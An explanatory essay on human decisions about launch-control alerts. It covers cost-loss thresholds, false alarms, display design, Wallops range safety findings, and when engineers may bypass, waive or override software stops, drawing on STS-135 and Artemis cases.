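Suppose that stopping the countdown costs *C*, losing the vehicle costs *L*, and stopping always prevents the loss. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle will fail if it launches. Launching then has an expected cost of *pL*, while stopping costs *C* whether or not there was a fault. Stopping is cheaper when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*.

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, and *Predictability and economic value* traces it to Ångström in 1922. Carter's NASA-funded study, *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972), credits Thompson and Brier with showing in 1955 that the rule minimises expense over a long series of decisions. In Palmer and Richardson's example from *Decisions, decisions…!*, a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss is worth taking whenever the forecast probability exceeds 10%.

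Some fields write the threshold differently. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper about computer security alerts, divides the cost of a false alarm by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. This formula counts only the cost of mistakes, so it omits the cost of scrubbing a launch when the fault is real. If the cost of a miss includes only what a stop would have saved, *L* − *C*, the formula becomes *C*/(*C* + *L* − *C*), which is *C*/*L* again. Confusing the two definitions barely changes the threshold when the loss is much larger than a stop's cost. With a loss 200 times the cost of a stop, the threshold is 0.4975% instead of 0.5%.

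The most important thing missing from the rule is risk to people. A company could put a money value on lives and add it to *L*, which would lower the threshold, but the casualty limits in the licensing rules apply however much a scrub costs. Those limits protect the public, not the crew. For a crewed launch, someone with authority has to decide how much risk to the astronauts to accept before a cost ratio can play any role.

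Stopping also doesn't always prevent the loss, because the fault may still be there when the team tries again. If stopping prevents only a fraction *s* of losses, the threshold rises to *C*/(*sL*), so it doubles when stopping prevents half of them.

*C* also rises as the launch window runs out, because a short hold is then more likely to end the whole attempt. A tool that followed the rule exactly would therefore raise its threshold as the window closed, which would allow a greater risk of losing the vehicle. That may be the correct trade-off, but a tired team can talk itself into launching by the same reasoning. Launch commit criteria don't loosen as the window closes, which is a good reason to keep them separate from a tool whose threshold depends on *C*.

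Minimising the long-run average expense makes sense for an organisation that can survive an occasional loss. Carter also describes a strategy for operators with little capital, who take precautions more often to avoid a ruinous run of losses. When Carter applied both strategies to airport cloud forecasts for Seattle, the cautious strategy cost 11.2% of the losses that precautions could have prevented, compared with 10.3% for the long-run strategy. A company with one rocket and one customer might find the extra cost worthwhile.

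The alert threshold also depends on whose costs go into the ratio. *On the use of Bayesian decision theory for issuing natural hazard warnings* calculates separate warning rules for a forecaster and for the people who receive the warnings. Under the public's rule, the three most severe of eight forecast categories led to a red warning. Under the forecaster's rule, none did, because the forecaster lost more from false alarms. A company selling a launch tool could be in a similar position if customers complained about every needless scrub. The people responsible for the launch should therefore set the costs, and the developer should not hide them in the software.

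### An alert that is usually wrong

Take an invented tool that watches for one kind of fault. The fault is present in 1 of every 200 countdowns and would destroy the vehicle. The tool detects it 95% of the time and raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy countdowns. In 20,000 countdowns, the average results would be:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No fault | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
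| Total | 1,090 | 18,910 | 20,000 |

An alert is correct in 95 of 1,090 cases, or about 8.7% of the time. An engineer who knows only that the tool "detects 95% of faults" could easily expect an alert to be correct 95% of the time. The actual figure is much lower because healthy countdowns far outnumber faulty ones. When the tool gives no alert, the chance of a fault is 5 in 18,910, or about 0.03%.

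Now suppose *C*/*L* is 0.5%, so losing the vehicle costs as much as 200 scrubs. The risk after an alert is more than 17 times the threshold, so stopping is correct even though more than nine in ten alerts are false. When there is no alert, the risk is well below the threshold, so the team should launch.

Without the tool, launching every time would lose 100 vehicles and cost as much as 20,000 scrubs. Stopping every time would cost the same. Following the tool would result in 1,090 scrubs and five lost vehicles, for a total cost equal to 2,090 scrubs. However, this example makes the tool look especially valuable because the user's cost-loss ratio and the normal frequency of the event are both 0.5%. According to CAWCR, an Australian weather research body, a warning is worth most to a user when the two are equal.

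If *C*/*L* were 10%, as it might be for a cheap test rocket with a very expensive delay, an 8.7% risk wouldn't justify a stop, and the team would do better to ignore the tool. If *C*/*L* were 0.1%, even the ordinary risk of 0.5% would be too high. The team could then launch only if the tool was working and had raised no alert, so a software crash would be a reason to stop.

The rule doesn't require the team to scrub immediately after an alert. If there is time for a hold, engineers can check for a fault. If an independent check exactly as accurate as the tool also finds a fault, the probability of a fault rises from 8.7% to about 64%. If the check finds nothing, the two results cancel out and the probability returns to 0.5%, where it was before either result. Describing such an alert as "cleared" makes the rocket sound safer than it is, because the risk is still about twenty times that of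 a countdown with no alert.

### What repeated false alarms do to operators

A team that runs 100 countdowns a year would get five or six alerts a year from this tool, with about one real detection every two years. An engineer might see ten false alarms before a true one. If the team used twenty independent tools like this one, 64% of healthy countdowns would have at least one false alarm.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes frequent false alarms as the usual result of a fail-safe approach, in which designers set thresholds low to avoid missing anything. Operators who often get false alarms may trust the system less, respond more slowly and respond to fewer alarms. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect.

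*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* (2007) distinguishes how readily people act on an alert from how readily they relax when there isn't one. False alarms mainly reduce people's readiness to act, and misses mainly reduce their readiness to relax. A launch tool with a low threshold would therefore tend to produce engineers who doubt its alerts but assume all is well when it gives none. This is dangerous when a real fault produces a weak signal, because the engineer isn't looking for it, and when it produces a strong one, because the engineer has learned to discount it.

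Experiments differ on how much false alarms affect responses to later warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had experienced a false alarm moved over more slowly for a real emergency vehicle, but two false alarms slowed them no more than one did. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable, and cites simulator studies in which compliance barely changed with the false alarm rate.

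Air traffic control is a closer match to launch control, because trained people watch live data under strict rules. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records around 497 real-world alerts warning that two aircraft might come too close. Although 47% of the alerts were false, controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but this doesn't prove that they were ignoring danger, since many alerts were very brief.

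The controllers' ability to anticipate alerts was probably the important factor. They watched the aircraft themselves, so the alert was a backup to their own judgment. An engineer who sees only a model's output can't anticipate its alerts this way and might be more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect.

False alarms also cause problems when people keep responding to them. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, studied a system in which almost every conflict alert was false. Of 26 controllers they surveyed, 19 reported a higher workload and 10 reported being less aware of the traffic situation. These are the controllers' own impressions, not measurements of performance.

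Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out how the cry-wolf effect changes the best threshold. In their version of the fable, six villagers who answer a cry each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would eat three sheep worth $200 each, so *C*/*L* is 60/600, or 10%. The boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of one is more than 10%, and as many as nine in ten of his cries could be false. This threshold works only if the villagers keep coming despite the false alarms.

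Roulston and Smith then let the share of people who respond depend on the warning threshold. In their simplest version the two are equal, so 30% of people act on warnings if forecasters warn at probabilities of 30% or above. If every forecast probability is equally common and the precaution is so cheap that *C*/*L* is close to zero, the best threshold is still 1/√3, or about 58%. In a more general version, with *C*/*L* at 1% and users only slightly intolerant of false alarms, the best threshold was about 30%, and using it instead of 1% more than halved the expected cost. The saving was below 5% when high probabilities were rare and users were very intolerant of false alarms.

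Serious launch faults are rare, so raising the threshold may not gain much, but the gain depends on how people respond to alerts. If engineers heeded only half the alerts in the 20,000-countdown example, the total loss, measured in scrubs, would rise from 2,090 to about 11,000. Suppose a higher threshold cut detection to 80% and false alarms to 1%, and engineers then heeded 90% of alerts. The loss would be about 5,900, which is much lower than when half the alerts are ignored but still nearly three times as high as with the original threshold and every alert heeded. Before it gives up detections, a launch organisation should try a procedure that requires engineers to check each alert, which a weather service can't require of the public.

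### Vista and the value of showing more

An engineer who has to check an alert needs to find the relevant data quickly. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes how NASA's Vista project approached this problem. Vista helped flight engineers at Mission Control in Houston monitor the Space Shuttle's propulsion in flight. The project began in 1991, and its second version went into service in 1993. Vista is a relevant precedent because it calculated the probabilities of faults and recommended actions in real operations, though not in countdowns.

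Vista was built for the engineers responsible for the large engines that changed the Shuttle's orbit and the small thrusters that controlled its position. Their old main screen was crowded with readings from both. Vista combined the readings in a network of causes and effects, including the ways sensors fail, that engineers had built by hand. When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, Vista listed the possible faults by probability and the possible actions by expected benefit. The panel for a suspect system grew to show more detail, but the panels kept their relative positions so engineers would know where to look.

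Horvitz and Barry then asked when an extra piece of data is worth showing. The computer already has it, so displaying it is free, but reading it takes time. Let *E* be the data on the screen, *D* all the data the computer has, and *t*(*E*) the time an engineer needs to read *E*. Let *u*(*A*, *H*, *t*) be the value of taking action *A* after a delay *t* when the true condition is *H*. The method has three steps:

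1. Find *A*(*E*), the action that an expert who saw only *E* would choose.
2. Calculate how good this action really is, using all the data: *V*(*E*) = Σ *p*(*H* | *D*) × *u*(*A*(*E*), *H*, *t*(*E*)), where the sum covers every possible condition.
3. Repeat both steps with the extra data *e* on the screen. The net value of showing it is *V*(*E* + *e*) − *V*(*E*).

If the delay is ignored, extra data has no value when it would leave the expert's choice unchanged. In a simple stop-or-launch decision, a reading is therefore worth showing only if it would move the probability of failure across *C*/*L*. When the delay is included, showing a reading that doesn't change the choice can do harm.

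The motivating case is a Shuttle engine that seems to develop a problem during a critical burn. Continuing the burn could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, but stopping early could leave the Shuttle unable to reach its orbit and force it to ditch in the ocean. Engineers could also redirect fuel to other engines. The old main screen didn't show trends in the readings, which could help reveal whether a sensor was failing.

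To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that continuing the burn with a real propellant failure causes a loss of 100 and halting it causes a loss of 20. From the main screen, an expert would estimate a 10% chance of a real failure. The expected loss from continuing would be 10, so the expert would continue. The computer also has the trend data, which raises the chance to 60% and the expected loss from continuing to 60. An expert who saw the trend would halt, at a loss of 20. Ignoring delay, showing the trend therefore reduces the expected loss by 40.

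The engine keeps burning during the five seconds it takes to read the trend. If a real failure has a 10% chance of destroying the Shuttle in that time, the expected loss from halting late is 20 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 26, so showing the trend is still worth 34. If the chance is 70%, the expected loss is 62, and showing the trend is worth −2. In that case, the computer should not show the graph, even though it has calculated that the burn should stop. The remaining options are a direct recommendation or an automatic stop.

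Horvitz and Barry also developed a version for less expert users. It replaces the expert's choice with the probability that a user with a given level of training would take each action. Trainers built these user models by starting from the expert's network and removing distinctions that trainees miss. Building them takes a lot of work, so the simpler version, which uses the expert's choice, suited live operations, where only experts made the decisions.

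If the computer's model omits a kind of fault, it will assign no value to the readings that would reveal it, and the display may leave them out. Vista partly guarded against this by letting engineers call up any data by hand. A prototype of the third version used the method to highlight important readings in colour, which is safer than hiding the others. Horvitz and Barry report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they give no measurements of decision speed or quality. A launch company could reuse the method but would have to test whether it helps.

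### Six ways to show the same alert

The false hydrogen reading that stopped STS-93 makes a good test case. A modern tool could present it in several ways, and a real display might combine them:

| Display | What the engineer might see |
|---|---|
| Warning without a recommendation | "Hydrogen reading abnormal" |
| Recommendation | "Stop the countdown" |
| Stated uncertainty | "Abnormal: about 1 in 11 alerts like this is a real leak" |
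| Explanation | "Abnormal because the level rose fivefold in one sample" |
| Raw data beside the advice | The warning next to recent readings from the main and backup instruments |
| Operator's judgment first | A request for "go", "no-go" or "unsure", and then the warning |

The best evidence concerns whether the tool should display a warning or a recommendation. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do. Pilots with either display did better than those with no aid when the information was accurate and worse when it was wrong, especially with the command display and with unfamiliar kinds of icing.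 Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice unless the aid is perfectly reliable, and named space flight among the fields where this could apply.

Nine pilots per group is a small sample, and an icing encounter leaves more room for choice than a broken launch limit. On STS-93, the launch rules already specified what the engineer should do when the reading went over 600, so a "stop" display would have done little except speed up the response. The finding matters more for a model that detects a pattern no rule covers, because the engineer then has to work out what the pattern means. It matters most for a tool that could recommend "go", because following that advice when it is wrong could lose the rocket.

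A road-salting experiment gives some support for stating the uncertainty in an alert. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people use a temperature forecast and a decision aid to decide whether to salt a town's roads. A press release about the study, InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), reports that people are more likely to trust and follow a warning that includes a probability. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* similarly concludes that people stop complying with volcano alerts most when they see them as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, so it may help to present the alerts as signs of raised risk. An engineer who has read that an alert has a 1 in 11 chance of being right would expect about ten false alerts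 for every correct one.

The probability has to be accurate. LightningCast's figures run too high, so displaying them would give a launch team precise-looking numbers that overstated the risk. To avoid this kind of error, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* corrects its model's confidence before comparing it with the cost threshold. It also forwards very uncertain alerts that fall slightly below the threshold, which catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms.

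More information about a tool can also make people worse at using it. In *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, nearly 600 people searched images with a detection aid. Those given more information about the aid raised more false alarms when it was right 33% or 66% of the time, but there was no difference when it was right 83% of the time. A smaller experiment, *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, compared an introduction that stressed the aid's benefits with one that stressed its drawbacks. When the aid was wrong, people warned about the drawbacks raised fewer false alarms, but with 40 participants the statistical evidence was weak. Together, the experiments suggest that a fuller description of a tool won't necessarily make people more sceptical of it.

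Neither experiment tested explanations of individual alerts. Fixed limits and Iverson's monitoring program already show which measurements led to an alert. With more complex models, the explanation may be wrong, and an engineer with eight seconds left has no time to check it.

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of showing raw data beside a launch tool's advice, but the practical argument for showing it is strong. Engineers needed other data to judge both the hot battery reading on Artemis II and the hydrogen reading on STS-93. A display that replaced the readings with a red light would have hidden that evidence. Raw data takes time to read, however, which Vista's formula can take into account. A graph that helps at T-9 minutes may only get in the way at T-15 seconds.

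Recording the engineer's judgment before showing the tool's advice is also untested in launch control. It would help keep the two judgments independent, which makes a second check worthwhile, but it would delay the warning. The delay might be reasonable before a readiness poll, when the engineer has to give an answer anyway and has minutes to reconsider. It would be a mistake for an alarm in the last half-minute, when three seconds spent entering an opinion could use up the time needed for a cutoff.

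### The Wallops range safety review

A range safety room is much busier than the usual laboratory study, which gives each person one screen and one task. *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility* (Null, Daiker and colleagues, 2019) describes how a NASA team studied the room at Wallops in Virginia in 2018 and 2019, when it was about to replace a display system more than 20 years old. The team watched training exercises and two launches, interviewed staff, and visited the ranges at Cape Canaveral, Vandenberg and Point Mugu. The team had hoped to assess prototypes of the new displays, but none were available, so it based its recommendations on observation, interviews and design standards. The review describes the work but doesn't measure whether a particular display would improve it.

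During the countdown for a small research rocket in August 2018, an 80-foot patrol boat appeared in the danger area with less than 15 minutes to go. The surveillance officer calculated the risk by hand to make the go/no-go call. Several colleagues crowded round the officer's screens, asked questions and tried to help. The officer didn't report feeling more stressed, but the reviewers thought the crowding could have affected the calculation or delayed the answer.

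Something similar had happened at an earlier Antares launch attempt, when an intermittent radar signal suggested that an aircraft was in the restricted zone. People gathered round the surveillance officer, the room became noisy, and communication broke down. The two officers responsible for range safety and the flight termination system left their consoles to join the discussion. The team scrubbed the launch, which the reviewers considered the right result.

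Null and colleagues used a ten-level scale of automation, from fully manual work to a system that people can't interrupt. Most of the range safety officer's tasks were at the bottom of the scale. For the boat calculation, they recommended level 5, at which software offers options and a person chooses. Wallops introduced a system with a risk calculation module during the review. The calculation suits software because it is well defined and the person doing it by hand is under pressure. Automating it also fits the pilots' results in the icing experiment, because showing the officer the calculated risk describes the situation without recommending an action.

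They recommended more automation for switching displays. Officers first followed the rocket's present position, then had to switch to a map of its predicted impact point. On the old system, they had to do this just as the rocket began to tilt, using both hands to press three keys on a keyboard that wasn't directly in front of them. At level 9, the software would switch the display by itself, and the officer could step in if necessary. A switching mistake would be easy to notice and reverse, unlike a mistaken destruct command.

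Other problems arose because staff had to interpret too much of the data themselves. The screen showed the voltages of the flight termination batteries, but with no colour change or alert when they moved towards an unhealthy level. Staff stuck printed notes round the edges of their screens to help interpret the numbers. On one display, white lines represented both the planned path and a plot of inverse velocity against time. The destruct lines were magenta, although an instructor said they ought to be red. A new tool that used red, amber and green for its advice would have to avoid giving any colour in this system a second meaning.

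An earlier NASA study at Wallops, which Null and colleagues include in their report, found that users turned to live video of the launch pad when the vehicle status display was confusing or contradictory. It recommended keeping the video within their main field of view. This is modest evidence for showing raw data beside advice, since experienced operators already consulted raw data on their own. The study also proposed a "classic" mode so that people could go back to the familiar display while they learned the new one.

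During the Antares launch countdown in November 2018, the flight safety officer had to watch for high-altitude wind data that came by email instead of through the main system. It arrived three and a half minutes before liftoff. A monitor at another position failed during the same countdown, its replacement didn't work properly, and the team finished the countdown without it. If a new tool's advice appeared on only one screen, a similar failure could remove it without warning, and colleagues might assume that no advice meant no problem.

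Range safety staff could listen to as many as 24 voice channels at once, but had no formal training in doing so. Several said that chatter during the November launch distracted them and made them less aware of the situation. Operators at Vandenberg told the reviewers that making the audio seem to come from different directions helped them tell channels apart, and the review suggested that Wallops consider it. A spoken alert from a decision support tool would add another voice to those channels. The time budget for a late stop allows an engineer a second or two to notice a warning, which is realistic only if they can hear it.

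Many important conversations don't take place on those channels. After Vandenberg had to destroy a rocket, staff found that about 90% of the discussion had been off the recorded network, even though they considered their training thorough. Wallops had seated its two key officers at opposite ends of the console partly to make them use the network, but they still got up to talk when something went wrong. The officers wanted to sit where they could see each other's screens, and the reviewers recommended a layout that let them cross-check each other's information.

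## Overriding the software

People in launch control can override their software in four ways. They can stop a countdown that the software would have continued, or ignore a tool's advice. They can bypass a measurement they believe is false, so that it no longer holds up the launch. Or they can waive a criterion and knowingly launch even though it isn't met.

US launch practice treats these acts very differently. The entries for ignoring advice are inferences, because decision support tools don't appear in the published launch rules.

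| Override | Who can do it | Evidence and approval | Record | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the count | Anyone with a stop switch, or a specialist who calls for a stop | One worrying reading, with no second approval | The stopped clock and a report on the cause | Booster ignition, on the Shuttle |
| Ignore advice | Whoever receives the advice | That person's own judgment | None, unless somebody logs it | The last moment when the advice could change the decision |
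| Bypass a measurement | Engineers judge the reading, and whoever controls the clock lets it resume | Other evidence that the condition holds | The fault and how the team resolved it | The last point from which the count can resume or restart |
| Waive a criterion | Someone with authority over the requirement | A documented case for proceeding | The waiver and its reasons | The same point in principle, but usually much earlier |

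Ignoring the software's advice leaves less of a record than other ways of overriding it. Suppose a weather tool recommends a hold, but the weather officer sees that the weather satisfies every criterion and reports "green". The officer doesn't need anyone's approval or have to press a switch. If the launch goes well, nobody has a reason to review the disagreement, although the officer may only have been lucky. A launch company could learn more if the tool stored each recommendation with the operator's response and a short reason, which the operator could add after the launch. The log should also show whether the operator acknowledged the advice, so that reviewers can distinguish rejected alerts from ones nobody saw.

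A bypass and a waiver can look alike from outside, since both let a countdown resume despite a reading outside its limits. A team uses a bypass when it concludes that the instrument is wrong and the condition is met, and a waiver when it accepts that the condition isn't met. A team that calls a reading false while seriously doubting that it is, in effect, grants itself a waiver without the documented case or approval that a waiver needs.

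### The vent arm on STS-135

On 8 July 2011, the countdown for the last Shuttle flight stopped automatically at T-31 seconds. The cause was a computer's report that the gaseous oxygen vent arm was not fully retracted (Fricke, 2011, *STS-135 Space Shuttle Mission Report*). This arm reached over the top of the fuel tank to carry away oxygen vapour before launch. If the arm was still in the way, the rising Shuttle could hit it (AmericaSpace, 2011, *The End*).

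Janine Pape announced the hold from the sequencer console. The launch window was five minutes long, and about three and a half minutes of hold time remained, according to AmericaSpace's *‘Atlantis, Go’* (2021). The team turned a remotely controlled camera towards the arm and saw that it had retracted. The count resumed after 2 minutes 18 seconds, with a little over a minute to spare.

The sequencer correctly stopped because it had no confirmation that the arm was clear. The team was also right to resume, because the camera showed where the arm was without depending on the sensor that had failed to confirm the retraction. A second reading from the same sensor would have been much weaker evidence, because whatever had caused the first error could have caused another.

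This was a bypass rather than a waiver because nobody had to accept the risk of launching with the arm in the way. If the camera had been broken or its view blocked, the team would have had about three minutes to find other proof or scrub. A decision support tool could have saved time by showing the camera view as soon as the reading failed, without advising whether to launch.

### The engine temperature on Artemis I

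The team for the first Artemis I attempt, on 29 August 2022, had more time than the STS-135 team but weaker evidence. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson called the scrub at 8:34 a.m. after an unplanned hold at T-40 minutes, according to collectSPACE's *NASA scrubs first Artemis I launch attempt due to rocket engine issue* (2022). The engineers had run out of time to determine why engine three seemed too warm.

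NASASpaceflight (2022) reported that the engines were supposed to be at −420 degrees Fahrenheit, give or take 40 degrees. The bottom of that range is roughly absolute zero, so only the upper limit of −380 mattered. Engines one, two and four were at about −410, and the sensor on engine three read about −380, according to AmericaSpace's *NASA Targeting Sep 3 for Next Launch Attempt of Artemis 1* (2022). Even allowing for rounding, engine three's reading was very close to the limit. If engine three was as cold as the others, its sensor was wrong by about 30 degrees.

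The next day, John Honeycutt, who managed the rocket programme, said that pressure readings and other data suggested the hardware was healthy and the sensor was faulty. Scientific American quoted him as saying that the sensor's behaviour "doesn't line up with the physics of the situation". This was a reasonable argument for a bypass, but the evidence was less direct than a picture of a retracted arm, because engineers had to infer how cold the engine was from the pressure and flow of the hydrogen. The day before, the team had not agreed which other measurements would be enough to prove that the engine was ready.

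The two cases suggest that the type of evidence can matter more than the time available. A little over two minutes was enough to settle a question with a camera, but a long hold was not enough to settle an argument about physics. Engineers can decide in advance which independent measurements would justify ignoring each important sensor. A tool could then display those measurements together when that sensor gives a doubtful reading.

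Replacing the sensor would probably have meant rolling the rocket back to its assembly building, so NASA changed the launch rule before the next attempts instead. Unlike a waiver, a new rule applies to every later countdown, and engineers can examine it without the time pressure of a countdown. Changing the rule is a good solution only if the remaining measurements would still show when an engine was actually too warm.

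### Judging a reading false on Artemis II

The Artemis II team also judged a high battery temperature reading in the launch abort system to be false. The reading was out of range at 5:45 p.m., and by 6:05 the team had blamed the sensor, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Today Still Looking Good for Artemis II*. The clock kept running in the meantime, but Newsday (2026) reported that the count could not pass the six-minute mark unless the team was confident in the batteries. The timing makes sense because the abort system was due to become available 40 seconds after that mark.

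In its launch-day log, NASA described the temperature only as higher than expected. If "out of range" meant outside a launch limit, the team bypassed a measurement, but if the temperature was merely unusual, they dismissed a worrying reading that hadn't broken any criterion. No waiver appears in the log for the battery or anything else, but the log is a public summary, so NASA may have granted one without listing it there.

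NASA wrote that the problem was "believed to be an instrumentation issue", which leaves some doubt. None of these accounts gives the evidence that persuaded the engineers. The successful flight didn't show whether they were right, because the crew never needed the abort system. Many bypasses involve a sensor that monitors a backup, and a safe launch doesn't show that the backup would have worked.

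The communication problem with the flight termination system made the range "no-go", but the countdown continued while a launch controller hurried to the assembly building to fetch Shuttle-era equipment. The team satisfied the requirement another way, using a test to show that the system would work, so it didn't need to waive the requirement or dismiss a measurement.

Both problems show that a "no-go" doesn't always have to stop the countdown immediately. The team could continue other work as long as it solved each problem before a certain point. A tool that required a hold for every problem would waste this time. A more useful alert would show the last point in the countdown at which the team could still clear the fault.

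### A waiver for the Shuttle's booster

Besides the vent arm problem, STS-135 had a waiver for a hydraulic power unit in one of its solid boosters. Before fuelling began, engineers found that the unit had violated a 30-day requirement on how long its bearings could soak. They opened a problem report, and managers accepted the waiver during fuelling. According to Fricke, they accepted it because the system had stayed pressurised downstream of a fuel valve, which met the intent of the requirement.

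Engineers gave the kind of explanation a waiver needs by identifying what the requirement was meant to achieve and arguing that the hardware had achieved it by other means. Nobody disputed the records or claimed that the bearings had met the requirement. The mission report doesn't describe the requirement as a launch commit criterion, and it records no violations of the boosters' launch commit criteria once fuelling began.

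The team had hours to consider the booster, but it would have had very little time to consider a waiver near the end of the count. The three-minute holds available after T-6 minutes on Artemis II were hardly long enough to write a case for launching, find the people who could approve it and hear any objections. If a waiver looks necessary that late, returning the count to T-10 minutes at least gives people time to read it.

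### Why stopping is easier than proceeding

The cost-loss rule explains why a launch team needs so much more evidence to proceed than to stop. Let *p* be the probability that a bad reading is true, and *q* the probability that the fault would destroy the vehicle if it were real. With the same *C* for stopping and *L* for losing the vehicle, proceeding makes sense only if

*p* × *q* < *C*/*L*.

If losing the vehicle costs 200 times as much as a scrub and the fault would certainly destroy it, *p* has to be below 0.5%, so the team must be at least 99.5% sure that the reading is false before launching. An engineer who is 95% sure that the sensor is broken doesn't yet have a good reason to launch, and even a 1% suspicion of a fatal fault is a good reason to stop. If the fault would destroy the vehicle only one time in ten, 95% is enough. On Artemis I, managers thought that the sensor "may" be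 faulty, which is much less certain than 99.5%.

Near liftoff, there may be no time to get a second opinion before stopping the count. The team can usually reconsider a hold and resume the count, but it can't take back a launch. So it makes sense to let one person stop the count and to have several people agree before it resumes.

This arrangement can do harm by making people reluctant to speak up. An engineer with a vague concern may be tempted to keep quiet, knowing that a hold will probably use up the launch window and that nobody can resume the count without an investigation. Launch teams can reduce this pressure by making short holds routine and resuming promptly when somebody has answered the concern, as they did on STS-135.

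Stopping can also be dangerous. On Artemis II, technicians spent more than four hours at the launch pad after the tanks were full, helping the astronauts aboard and closing the hatches. After a needless scrub, people have to repeat this work beside a fuelled rocket. The danger is greater if software wrongly triggers an abort during the climb to orbit, because the crew has to make an emergency descent from a rocket that may have been working.

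Frequent false stops can make a bypass seem routine. If the same sensor fails in countdown after countdown, engineers may start bypassing it out of habit, even when its reading is correct. A team that has bypassed a sensor several times should replace it or change the rule, instead of relying on people to judge each reading carefully.

### NASA's requirement for manual override

NASA's best-known rule on overriding software applies to astronauts, not launch controllers. It comes from NPR 8705.2, the agency's procedure for certifying that a spacecraft is fit to carry people. The latest version in NASA's list of directives is Revision C, *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017). The list gives an expiry date of 10 July 2025, but NASA had already extended the original date by three years, so the procedure may still be in force.

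The override requirement is now in a separate technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. NASA (2023) moved the technical requirements there from chapter 3 of NPR 8705.2 without changing them. Requirement 4.4.2, which NASA reproduces in its software engineering handbook, requires crewed space systems to let the crew manually override "higher level software control and automation". Its examples include software that starts an abort or changes the system's configuration or mode. The requirement applies only when switching to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event".

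Because of that condition, the standard doesn't require a manual control for moments when the rocket would break up in the second or two it took a pilot to take over. The standard defines a catastrophic event as one that kills or permanently disables somebody on board, or an unplanned loss of a major part of the system that could do so. The requirement also covers only what the crew is able to do, and includes no guidance on when overriding the software would be wise.

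"Crew" means trained people on board, so the requirement gives no new powers to the launch director or the engineers on the ground. It gave no one new powers on Artemis I, which had no crew. Parts of the standard do apply to the launch pad, however. The crewed system includes the pad equipment that interacts with the spacecraft, and "critical software" includes ground software whose behaviour could lead to a catastrophic event or an abort. A launch sequencer could plausibly meet that definition. It is less clear whether a tool that only advises an engineer would, because a person decides whether to act on its output.

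Under a companion requirement, a crewed system must be able to keep the crew alive without help from the crew or the ground. NASA advises designers to consider cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated. NASA therefore wants astronauts to be able to take over from the software, but doesn't want their survival to depend on their doing so.

A programme that can't meet one of these requirements needs a different kind of approval than a launch team needs to waive a temperature limit. NASA has a general process for granting relief from its safety requirements, but NASA (2021) lists human rating among the exceptions.

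### Should people have the final say?

Many designers start from the principle that a person should have final authority over automation. The Aerospace Corporation's *Key Issues in Human Systems Integration* (2020) lists it among ten such principles, each with an objection adapted from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The objection to this one is that human authority is "not always the safest way", because people can't be trusted with it in many systems. Another objection is that people can't control anything that changes faster than about once a second, so they can't be in control in the last moments before liftoff.

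The best argument for human authority is that people notice things no rule covers. A program that knew only the written criteria could not have invented a test during a countdown, as the Artemis II engineers did, or raised hazards outside those criteria, as the weather officers could.

People can also dismiss a correct warning, particularly when a launch has already slipped several times. Before *Challenger* launched, managers overruled engineers who thought the weather was too cold. A tired team could have been tempted to launch Starliner despite its missing backup computer.

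Much of this disagreement goes away if the power to stop a launch is considered separately from the power to proceed. People who notice something the rules don't cover mostly need the power to stop, and if they are wrong, the usual result is a scrub. Overriding correct software does the most damage when it lets a launch proceed. Launch sequencers already treat the two decisions differently. On the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978, a sequencer operates at roughly level 6 when it launches the rocket, because it acts unless a person intervenes in time. When it stops the count, it operates at level 7, because it acts and then informs people.

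The remaining dispute is over whether people should be able to proceed after the software has stopped the count. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let *f* be the share of the software's stops that are false, *a* the share of false stops that people correctly clear, and *b* the share of true stops that they wrongly clear. Assume that launching after a true stop always destroys the vehicle. For each stop, letting people override saves an average of *f* × *a* × *C* in needless scrubs. It costs (1 − *f*) × *b* × (*L* − *C*) in lost vehicles, because a scrub would have cost *C* anyway. Overriding is therefore worthwhile if

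*b*/*a* < [*f*/(1 − *f*)] × [*C*/(*L* − *C*)].

Suppose that nine in ten stops are false and *L* is again 200 times *C*. The right-hand side is then about 4.5%. If people correctly clear 80% of the false stops, the acceptable limit for wrongly clearing true ones is about 3.6%. If the software improves until only half of its stops are false, that limit falls to 0.4%.

Letting people overrule the software becomes harder to justify as it gets better at stopping the right launches. A new learned model with many false alarms needs a procedure for clearing them. The check on a rocket's engines just before the clamps release is narrow and well tested, and allowing people to overrule it would be reckless even if they could react in time. For software between these two cases, a launch company needs to know how often its own engineers overrule correct stops and how often they overrule false ones, and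 its launch history won't provide enough correct stops to measure this.

### What astronauts prefer

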